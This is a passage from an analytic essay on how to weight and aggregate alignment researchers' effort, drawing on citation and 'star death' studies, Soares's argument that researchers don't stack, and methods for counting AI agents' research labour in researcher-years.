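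Planners should also check whether any factor is counted twice. The QARY model gives a PhD student midway through the degree a scientist-equivalence of 0.1, then multiplies it by about 0.5 because the student hasn't reached peak productivity, which gives 0.05. The two factors are separate by definition, since scientist-equivalence compares otherwise similar work. But one of the replies defended the 0.1 by pointing out that becoming a scientist is selective and that scientists have over ten times as many citations. Selectivity is already part of the ability adjustment, and citation totals grow with years of experience, so the 0.1 probably overlaps with the adjustments for both ability and peak productivity.

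An effort model counts the field's growth twice if it applies the 20% discount to a future researcher-year and also values it at that year's lower marginal chance of success. The discount is justified by research becoming less neglected as the field grows, but the factor 1/z in the marginal chance already accounts for this. If z grows by 21% a year, that factor falls by 17% a year.

Comparing methods is another quick check. All of them imply some exchange rate between junior and senior researchers, and these rates are far apart:

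| Comparison | Junior's weight as a share of the senior's |
|---|---|
| PhD student and professor, QARY model | 0.01 |
| PhD student and scientist, QARY model | 0.10 |
| Scholar and mentor, MATS time values | 0.23 |
| First two years and fifth year onwards, 2026 calculator | 0.38 |

Some MATS scholars already had PhDs, so the pairs aren't identical, but that can't account for a range of nearly 40. Anyone who needs a weight for seniority can try several values and see whether the decision changes.

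The best check on ratings is to have two people rate the same researchers independently. If the raters are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their ratings is ρ², where ρ is each rater's correlation with true ability. The running example's ρ = 0.5 implies a correlation of only 0.25 between raters. Averaging the two ratings raises ρ to 0.63 and the log-spread of expected quality from 0.35 to 0.45, so a second rater is well worth having. A correlation between raters below 0.25 would mean that ρ = 0.5 was too optimistic. A higher correlation is less conclusive evidence of accuracy, because two raters who are both impressed by the same famous laboratory on a CV will agree even if they are wrong.

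## Combining individual weights into total effort

Once every researcher has a weight, a planner still needs an aggregation rule, the formula that turns individual qualities into total effort. The running example adds the qualities together, which assumes that two researchers with a quality of 1 are worth one with a quality of 2, whoever else is in the field. But output might depend only on the best contributor if a single solution is enough, or on having the right mix of leaders and supporters if researchers need each other.

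### Adding everyone up

The sum over all researchers is Q = Σq. It is convenient because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a planner can add up the expected qualities of 600 people without knowing which of them will be lucky.

The total doesn't show how many people carry it. The effective number does:

effective number = (Σq)² / Σq²

Economists use the same formula to count the effective number of firms in a market. If all 600 researchers were equally productive, the effective number would be 600, and if one person did everything, it would be 1. For a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1, the average of q² is e^(σ²), so the effective number is about N / e^(σ²). With σ = 1, that is 600/2.72, or about 221.

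The field still has Q = 600, and all 600 researchers contribute to it. The figure of 221 means that the field is as exposed to chance departures as a field of 221 equal researchers. If each person independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the field loses 10% of its output on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 600 equal researchers.

One person can noticeably change the effective number. If the best researcher had a quality of 26 instead of the typical 13, the effective number would fall from 221 to 176. It is about 530 when calculated from expected quality at hiring instead of realised output.

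### Counting only the best

At the other extreme, Q = max(q), the quality of the best single contributor. This makes sense if a problem needs one solution and the second-best attempt adds nothing.

Luck matters much more under this rule. The best of 600 forecasts is typically 2.8 times the average, while the best realised output is about 13 times the average, so a planner who put forecasts into the formula would underestimate the best contributor's output by a factor of more than four. People whose output is hard to predict also become more attractive, because their output can raise the maximum if it beats the forecast but usually can't lower it if it falls short.

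The tail of the quality distribution determines how fast the maximum quality grows with the number of researchers, n. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a quality of x falls as 1/x^α, and the expected best of n draws grows as n^(1/α), provided α is above 1. The power law that fit Kyvik's data on Norwegian faculty has α = 1.76. A lognormal distribution has a lighter tail, so its maximum grows more slowly.

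| Growth of the field | Sum | Best contributor, power law with α = 1.76 | Best contributor, lognormal with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1,200 | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| 600 to 6,000 | × 10 | × 3.7 | × 1.9 |

A participant in an online discussion of alignment strategy simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution and reported that the expected maximum grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws, n. That requires a tail exponent α close to 1, as in Lotka's inverse-square law. Most data on researchers suggest a lighter tail, so if a field's progress depends on its best contributor, adding researchers should produce much less than proportional gains.

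### Soares's argument that researchers don't add up

That discussion was about a 2023 claim by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical alignment work. Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would let it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and he didn't think later arrivals had sped either of them up much. He guessed that a like-minded collaborator or two and good operational support might make a leader twice as fast. He had also tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and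 none had worked.

Soares didn't blame anyone for this. He thought the range of possible ideas is very wide and few people have an intuition to guide them through it, so each new intuition tends to lead in a different direction. But it worried him, and he used a deliberately crude model to show why. In the model, every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so the field finishes 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join. He added that real approaches differ in length, so more people would shorten the wait somewhat, though not in proportion to their number.

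The result depends heavily on the fixed 30 years. One commenter proposed that each approach instead takes a random time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 30 years. The chance that a single approach is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). If there are n independent approaches, the chance that all of them are unfinished is

(e^(−t/30))ⁿ = e^(−nt/30)

If each leader pursues a separate approach, and each approach independently takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 30 years, then the wait for the first success among n approaches is also exponential, with a mean of 30/n years. With ten approaches, the first success would take three years on average, the same as if ten leaders had worked together ten times as fast. If the leaders are unequal, and a leader of quality q has a yearly success rate of q/30, the rates add and the expected wait is 30/Σq. So the sum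 can be the right rule even if the leaders don't help each other, because with more approaches, one of them is likely to succeed early by chance.

An exponential wait has an odd feature, though. An approach that hasn't succeeded yet is as likely to do so in its first month as in its three-hundredth, which is hard to believe of research that has to develop new concepts first. We can fix this by adding a minimum serial time s, the years an approach needs however lucky its leader is. If the average for one approach stays at 30 years, then

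expected wait = s + (30 − s)/n

If 10 years of the work must happen in sequence (s = 10), one approach takes 30 years on average, two pursued in parallel take 20, five take 14 and twenty take 11. Soares's model has s = 30 and the commenter's has s = 0, so Soares and the commenter disagree about how much of the work must happen in sequence, which nobody has measured.

Soares thinks a lot of alignment research has to be done serially. In another toy model, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. A field of 600 researchers would finish in 20 months if the work were perfectly divisible, but in this model it needs at least 25 years. He expects the serial part to be mainly theoretical, since new concepts have sometimes had to wait for a generation of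 researchers who grew up with the flaws of the old ones.

Both sides of this argument assume that the approaches would work eventually. Other commenters thought that most approaches will fail, and that nobody can tell which without trying them. If each approach has an independent 2% chance of being workable, ten approaches give an 18% chance that at least one is, and 100 give 87%. These figures depend on the chances being independent. If there is instead a 50% chance that no current approach can work, and otherwise each has an independent 4% chance, the average is still 2%, but 100 approaches give only a 49% chance that at least one is workable.

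Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, analyses the related problem of dividing a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Failure could mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, so the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If alignment is like this, some newcomers would do better to revisit a programme its founder has abandoned than to start another.

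Soares's evidence also drew objections. Academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment theory appears tend to reward original frameworks, so some of the scatter may come from the community's habits. Failed programmes can also help latecomers choose a better direction, even if they never use the results. A few failed attempts to coordinate research leaders are weak evidence that it can't be done, since good researchers aren't necessarily good at managing research.

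Soares is probably right that strong research leaders often go their own way. But he was describing people who set research directions, presumably a small part of a field of 600. Most of the others work on an agenda that someone else started.

### Leaders and supporters

In a complementary team, output depends on leaders and supporters together. Suppose the running example has 60 leaders (L) and 540 supporters (S), and the leaders' input accounts for 40% of the result, which is close to the share of output that the 60 most productive researchers have with σ = 1. A common formula from economics gives

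Q = 600 × (L/60)^0.4 × (S/540)^0.6

At the present mix, one more leader adds 4 to Q and one more supporter adds 0.67. A planner could instead use those two numbers as weights in a sum:

| Change | Sum with weights 4 and 0.67 | Team formula |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 600 |
| 540 more supporters | 960 | 909 |
| 60 more leaders | 840 | 792 |
| Both | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 30 leaders leave | 480 | 455 |
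| 54 leaders leave | 384 | 239 |

The two columns stay fairly close until nearly all the leaders have gone, so a sum with sensible weights can represent a team quite well. The sum is less accurate if supporters are useless without supervision. If each leader can direct at most nine people, another 540 supporters add nothing. Technical safety organisations have complained about a shortage of supervisors, which suggests that some of these organisations are near this limit. Newcomers may even lower output at first by taking up senior researchers' time.

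### Do the best papers build on ordinary ones?

The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. If he was right, leading researchers depend on many ordinary ones, and having fewer ordinary researchers would slow the leaders down. Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to the Nintil blog post *Newton hypothesis*, they checked whose work each of 84 physicists cited in their most-cited paper. The last column below shows what the running example would give if papers cited researchers in proportion to their contributions.

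| Group | Share of the field | Share of citations | Share of output with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 58% |
| Physicists with at least one award | 26% | 70% | 64% |
| Highly cited physicists | 8% | 43% | 34% |

The Coles concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest. But the figures are close to what a plain sum would produce with σ a little above 1. The field was very unequal, but the 74% of physicists without an award still received 30% of the citations.

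The Coles answered that the less distinguished physicists have many "functional equivalents", so if one of them hadn't done a piece of work, somebody else would have. It would be much harder to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who won the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physics. They tentatively suggested that physics could train far fewer people, perhaps half as many, and advance just as fast.

Stephen Cole later abandoned that suggestion. Nintil describes a 1985 study in which Cole and a colleague followed physicists who became assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, a period when hiring rose and then fell. The proportion whose work attracted citations hardly changed, although it should have fallen as hiring rose if the number of good physicists were fixed. The number of cited physicists therefore grew roughly in proportion to cohort size, as we would expect if total effort is the sum of individual weights.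 Of those hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations in the periods studied over 11 years. Nintil points out that physics might have managed without them if departments could have identified them in advance, but the evidence on forecasting research ability suggests that departments could have done so only in part.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the Coles' test on a much larger scale. They examined nearly 870,000 papers published in 2003, with 9.8 million references to papers published since 1996, and sorted both the citing and the cited papers by how often others had cited them. If Ortega was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should refer equally often to work of medium impact. Under the alternative, which they named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants,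 highly cited papers should cite other highly cited papers more than ordinary papers do.

The results supported the Newton hypothesis in the life, health, physical and social sciences, though the differences were much smaller in the physical and social sciences. To check whether authors were simply citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references from 2002, when nobody could yet know which papers would become famous, and found almost the same pattern. They suggested concentrating scarce funds on researchers who have already published high-impact work, especially in the life and health sciences.

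The data don't fully support that recommendation. Top papers also cited a fair amount of medium-impact work, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their authors could have managed without it. Ortega was writing about experimental science, but citations don't record technical help. Critics of the Coles added that bibliographies leave out much of what a paper relies on, since an author may cite one recent paper instead of the ten it builds on.

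Rodríguez Navarro and Brito reach the opposite conclusion from the shape of the citation distribution. Because one lognormal fits both the top 1% of papers and the rest, they infer that there is no separate elite and that all papers count. This doesn't follow either, because the distribution could be smooth whether the top papers depend on the rest heavily, slightly, or not at all. To find out which researchers depend on which others, we need cases where a researcher disappears from the field.

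### What happens when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession by funding, citations, patents or prizes, and identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active. They then followed these stars' co-authors at American medical schools, 5,267 pairs of star and co-author in all, and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who had not died.

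The surviving co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, and output fell more for those who worked on topics close to the star's. Losing a patron doesn't seem to explain the decline, since it did not depend on whether the star had been well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder. Losing the star's labor doesn't seem to explain it either, since recent and close collaborators did not fare significantly worse than others.

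Each star had 47 co-authors in the data, so a loss of 5–8% per co-author adds up to the output of 2.4 to 3.8 typical co-authors. In the running example, the top 5% of researchers have an average quality of 5.2. If their collaborators are average researchers and benefit as much as the life scientists did, each top researcher's weight should rise from 5.2 to somewhere between 7.5 and 9. The weight of an alignment researcher with ten collaborators would rise by only 0.5 to 0.8.

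But stars can also keep other researchers out of their subfields. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They used an algorithm to group papers by topic, which let them include researchers who had never worked with the star. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

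Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their control of money or journals to block these outsiders. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Some of their new work may have replaced work in the fields they left, so science as a whole could have gained less than the subfield did. Even so, adding a star's own output to the help they give collaborators can overstate what the subfield would lose without them. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. Like the life sciences, alignment research has small clusters around well-known people, but it is too young to have many long-standing leaders.

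### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government's dismissal of scientists in 1933 provides another test. In *Peer effects in science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger used data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who had lost department colleagues with those who had not, and found no evidence that losing colleagues, even excellent ones, made the remaining scientists less productive.

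By contrast, in Waldinger's early estimates, losing one co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's productivity by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. *Peer Effects in Science* also reports that the quality of local faculty was very important for PhD students, who didn't yet have a network outside their university.

The weights of established researchers in the same building can be added together, while co-authors, and supervisors and their students, are closer to a complementary team. Raising everyone's weight at an organisation just because one star works there would be a mistake.

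Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared the research fields of émigré chemists with those of other German chemists and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted, not from established inventors becoming more productive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that outsiders arrive when a star dies, because the émigrés brought ideas that were new to American inventors, whereas the dead stars had led established subfields. A leader who opens up a new area of alignment research may therefore add more to the total than their own work, but might discourage newcomers twenty years later.

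### Losses from working in parallel

Economists who study research have a parameter for how well simultaneous work adds up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe it as part of a standard equation for technological progress:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the current amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ measures the return to doing more research in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as much research gives twice the progress, and if λ = 0, extra research makes no difference. Values in between mean that researchers are "stepping on toes", for example by duplicating each other's work.

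Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of published estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns, which implies a λ well below 1. They also explain why such estimates are unreliable. For computer chess, it is unclear whether to count only people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Better equipment or neighbouring fields may also contribute to progress. The data are often so weak that no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0.

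Measuring research effort by headcount or money can also make λ look too low. If a field hires ten times as many people and their average quality halves, its quality-weighted effort grows fivefold. Someone who counts heads would estimate λ = 0.7 (5 is about 10^0.7), even if λ is 1 for quality-weighted effort. Applying a published λ to a quality-weighted total therefore risks correcting for the drop in average quality twice.

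The other aggregation rules correspond approximately to particular values of λ. For independent approaches with exponential waiting times, λ = 1. If only the best contributor counts in a field of around 600 researchers, λ is about 0.57 with the power law and 0.3 with the lognormal.

A low λ considerably changes the effort model's results. If each year adds Q^λ to accumulated effort instead of Q, and λ = 0.5, the years when the field was small count for relatively more. For a field that has grown by 21% a year, another year at its present size then adds about 10% to accumulated effort instead of 20%. If the range of possible difficulties above the present level is as wide as before, the chance of solving the problem that year falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. Doubling the field for the year would raise the chance only to 2.2%, compared with 5.8% when λ = 1.

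### Which rule fits which work

Soares himself thinks that studying the behaviour of existing AI systems is the easiest kind of alignment work to do in parallel. Two groups can test different models for deception, or study different parts of the same model, and each can produce a useful result without waiting for the other. Adding the individual weights works well for this research as long as the groups don't all run the same tests. If some duplication is unavoidable, a λ slightly below 1 would account for it.

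Theoretical work that aims at one conceptual solution is closer to the best-contributor rule, so it makes more sense to count independent approaches than people, and to allow for a minimum serial time. Suppose 30 of the 600 researchers each lead a separate approach that would take 30 years on average, of which at least ten are serial. The expected wait for the first solution is 10.7 years. Adding a second leader to the first shortened the wait by ten years, but adding another 30 to the current 30 would shorten it by only four months. Once there are a few dozen serious approaches, starting the research earlier is worth more than adding another leader.

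Projects that train large models or build monitoring systems inside AI companies are complementary teams, in which engineers, researchers and managers depend on one another and the most valuable hire is whoever is scarcest. Adding up individual weights still works for small changes in staffing, but the weights will be wrong after a hiring spree that brings in only one kind of person.

Effort on different kinds of work also has to be combined across the field. If evaluations are useful whether or not the theory succeeds, the contributions of the two can be added. If safe AI requires both a theoretical advance and the engineering to apply it, extra effort on one can't make up for the absence of the other. For a field of 600 people, most of whom do empirical work, adding the weights is a reasonable default, with somewhat higher weights for leaders who have many collaborators.

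## Counting AI research labour in the same unit

Adding up people's weights leaves out the growing share of the work done by AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents now write code, run experiments and propose methods for many researchers. To include them in Q, we have to express their work in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what a researcher of average quality contributes in a year without AI help. The definition excludes AI help to prevent double counting, because weights based on papers that people wrote with agents already include the agents' work.

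### Hours, speed-ups and finished research

One method counts the hours of human work that AI agents replace. A planner estimates how long people would have needed for the tasks the agents completed, subtracts the time people spent instructing the agents and checking their work, and divides by the hours in a working year.

Another method measures AI labour by how much it speeds up a human team. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a labour acceleration of Y as AI assistance that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work Y times faster. A team of N people with a labour acceleration of Y therefore gains N(Y − 1) researcher-years per year. The research itself may speed up by less than Y, because faster workers still have to wait for computing power.

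Experts can also judge only the finished research. They compare what a team produced using agents with what an average researcher produces in a year, ideally without knowing which work involved AI.

Suppose ten average researchers, each working 2,000 hours a year, use agents that run for a total of 60,000 hours. The agents' completed tasks would have taken people 24,000 hours, and the researchers spend 4,000 hours supervising, so the net saving is 20,000 hours, or ten researcher-years. But many of those tasks were extra tests and plots that nobody would otherwise have done, so the team thinks the agents are only as useful as if everyone worked 1.4 times faster, which adds four researcher-years. Experiments also had to queue for computing power, and outside experts judge the year's papers to be worth 11.5 average researcher-years, compared with the ten expected without agents.

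The table applies each method to the whole field of 600, using the effort model with 3,000 past researcher-years and an upper bound of a million.

| Method | Researcher-years added by the team's agents | Q if all 600 worked this way | Chance of success that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 600 | 3.1% |
| Judged quality | 1.5 | 690 | 3.6% |
| Speed-up | 4 | 840 | 4.2% |
| Hours replaced | 10 | 1,200 | 5.8% |
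| Agents' running time | 30 | 2,400 | 10.1% |

Judged quality comes closest to the definition of q, but it is slow and misses tools or data that prove useful later. Hours replaced is easier to measure but tends to be too high, because people give less valuable tasks to cheap labour. It also relies on a guess at how long each task would have taken a person. The speed-up is a workable compromise for planning if the people estimating it know to exclude low-value extras.

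### Research with a score to improve

AI agents have done best at alignment research where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and compared scores on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

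For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, which was a severe disadvantage because a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

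The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per problem. If the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four only 1.0, so the agents would usually win even if their average idea was no better. Making 150 attempts is still an advantage, but the result doesn't measure the quality of one agent.

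A human wage is no better for converting the agents' cost into hours of research than for converting a computing budget. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training, while the humans were paid $150 an hour, so five agents running for 6.4 hours would count as less than one hour of research.

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), tested whether agents could find better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 97% of the possible improvement in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. Human researchers achieved 23% in seven days. The "4x" is the ratio of those two scores and doesn't mean that the agents did the work of four times as many people. The scale stops at 100%, so if the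 humans had reached 50%, no agents could have scored more than twice as high. Converting the result into researcher-years would require an estimate of how long people would have taken to reach 97%.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, and hardware for experiments. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model can't explain why they did so much worse than the agents in the benchmark study.

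The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though they found a few minor results interesting.

The agents' main failing was poor judgement about what to do next. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors' but abandoned them after tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

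If a person would have needed a month to do the same engineering, each agent's work would count as a month of research under the hours-replaced method, but as almost nothing if measured by judged quality. The second figure is closer to what the field gained, although the same engineering could have been very useful if a researcher had chosen the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and saw nearly all the same failures.

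### What AI companies measure

Most agents work alongside people, so controlled experiments on agents alone cover only part of their contribution. Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

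Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Even if the ratings are right, the 26% is a share of the work, which can differ from the share of researcher-years. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, handing over 26% of the work saves 23% of people's time and gives a speed-up of 1.3. This estimate leaves out the gains from work where AI only assists, but it also assumes that people would otherwise have done the work Claude leads.

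Direct estimates of the speed-up differ widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied output by about four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 for labour acceleration. AI would produce that speed-up if it took over 35% of the work completely and didn't affect the rest, while a speed-up of four would require it to take over 75%. In its review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

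Research progress has increased by less than reported output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, yet the company doesn't believe its research is going twice as fast as it would without AI. The staff could still be right, because if progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, four times the labour would only double progress. But neither code nor reported output can be used as a measure of finished research.

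A more careful estimate would ask about each part of the job separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases. If we know what share of their time people used to spend on each phase, and how much faster each has become, then

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ(old share of time / speed-up of that phase)

The figures below are invented.

| Phase | Old share of time | Speed-up | New share of time |
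|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | 10% | 1 | 17% |
| Designing the research | 15% | 1.2 | 21% |
| Building code and datasets | 30% | 4 | 13% |
| Running experiments | 15% | 2 | 13% |
| Analysing results | 20% | 1.5 | 23% |
| Communicating | 10% | 1.3 | 13% |

The overall speed-up is 1.7. If building became instant, it would rise only to 2.0, because the other phases would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and The Decoder reports a case of it at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck.

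The figures above describe AI companies' research in general. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes both shares as conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

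For the running example, a speed-up of 1.5 seems a reasonable assumption. It raises Q from 600 to 900 and the chance of success that year from 3.1% to 4.5%. Researchers without access to the best models would gain less. People still supervise nearly all of this work, so multiplying their time by the speed-up is simpler than giving each agent a weight.

### Why the number of agents is misleading

About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If 12% of them worked on safety, matching safety's share of computing power, that would be 3,600 agents at one company, six times the 600 people in the field. Anyone who counted each agent as one researcher would conclude that human researchers hardly matter any more.

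OpenAI reports running time instead, which is slightly better. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to increase less than its measures of activity. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

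Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the benchmark study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power seeking. The set-up encouraged this, because the agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results. It did no obvious harm, since the range of ideas did not correlate with the agents' scores. According to NeuronFeed, Anthropic gave the nine copies in its earlier experiment different starting prompts to stop them from all finding the same solution.

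Shared mistakes are more dangerous when there is no benchmark to expose them. Suppose n agents each judge whether an alignment method is safe, and r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their judgements is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. With r = 0.2, nine agents are worth 3.5 independent ones, and 30,000 are worth only five. The formula doesn't apply to routine tasks such as running different experiments, where 30,000 agents really can do far more than five.

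Human judgement may then be the scarce input. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. In the team formula from the previous section, extra agents would be like extra supporters, whose value falls if the number of leaders stays fixed.

This may not last. According to the gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research question, but it is part of the same skill, which the agents in the open-ended study were bad at.

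### Whether AI makes researchers more equal

A 1.5x speed-up for the field could go mainly to its weakest researchers or to its strongest. If every researcher gains the same percentage, the log-spread stays at 1. Output becomes more equal if agents add the same amount to everyone's output, and less equal if better researchers gain a larger percentage, for example because they choose better tasks for their agents. AI could also bring everyone up to the same standard at some steps of research. If it removed the differences in four of Shockley's eight equally important factors, the log-spread would fall from 1 to 0.71.

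| Effect of AI in a field with σ = 1 | Share of top 10% | Median quality relative to the new average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 50% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Everyone gains 0.5 of an average researcher | 29% | 0.74 |
| Four of eight factors become equal | 28% | 0.78 |
| Better researchers gain more, so that σ = 1.3 | 51% | 0.43 |

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that AI agents could narrow the productivity gap between researchers. They started 30 agent runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups reached similar scores. If a person's initial idea makes so little difference, someone with poor ideas could get the same result as someone with good ones. But the experiment didn't compare good human ideas with bad ones, and it covered only problems with benchmarks. Agents might also narrow the gap by helping with technical problems.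 OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend sessions where colleagues give this kind of help, and that one team has stopped holding them. People who used to get stuck presumably gain most from an agent's help.

There are also signs of growing inequality among researchers. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use consumes over $600 of model use a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. If the distribution is lognormal, these figures imply a log-spread of about 1.9, nearly twice that of research output in the running example. High spending may reflect the type of work or waste, so output need not be as unequal as spending. In a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, estimates of the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. If the answers were accurate, relative output would differ sixfold.

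Existing skill may also affect the help people receive. An Economic Index report from Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. That could benefit experts, or it could just mean that Claude explains things at a level the user understands.

Estimating the new σ would require comparing the same researchers' output with and without AI, and none of this evidence does that. The new σ probably depends on the type of work. On problems with a clear score, agents can replace much of the skill that used to separate researchers, so σ should fall. In open-ended research, agents take over the engineering and leave people to judge which questions and results are worth pursuing. Researchers whose main strength was engineering lose their advantage, while those with good judgement can apply it to many more experiments. A planner can keep σ = 1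 for the field as a whole and try 0.7 and 1.3 as alternatives.

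## Valuing one more hire of typical skill

A typical hire is a new researcher whose expected quality is the median of the field. A few researchers do a large part of the work, so the median is below the average, and a headcount model will overvalue a typical hire. This error is small. The hire's effect on other people's work and who would have done the job otherwise both matter more.

### A formula for the marginal hire

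Suppose the qualities of individual researchers add up to Q, the field's effort per year. A hire of quality q who stays for good raises this to Q + q. If most of the work on the problem is still to come, total effort eventually rises by nearly the same proportion, q/Q. With logarithmic returns, the chance of success then rises by about

added chance = q / (Q ln(y/x))

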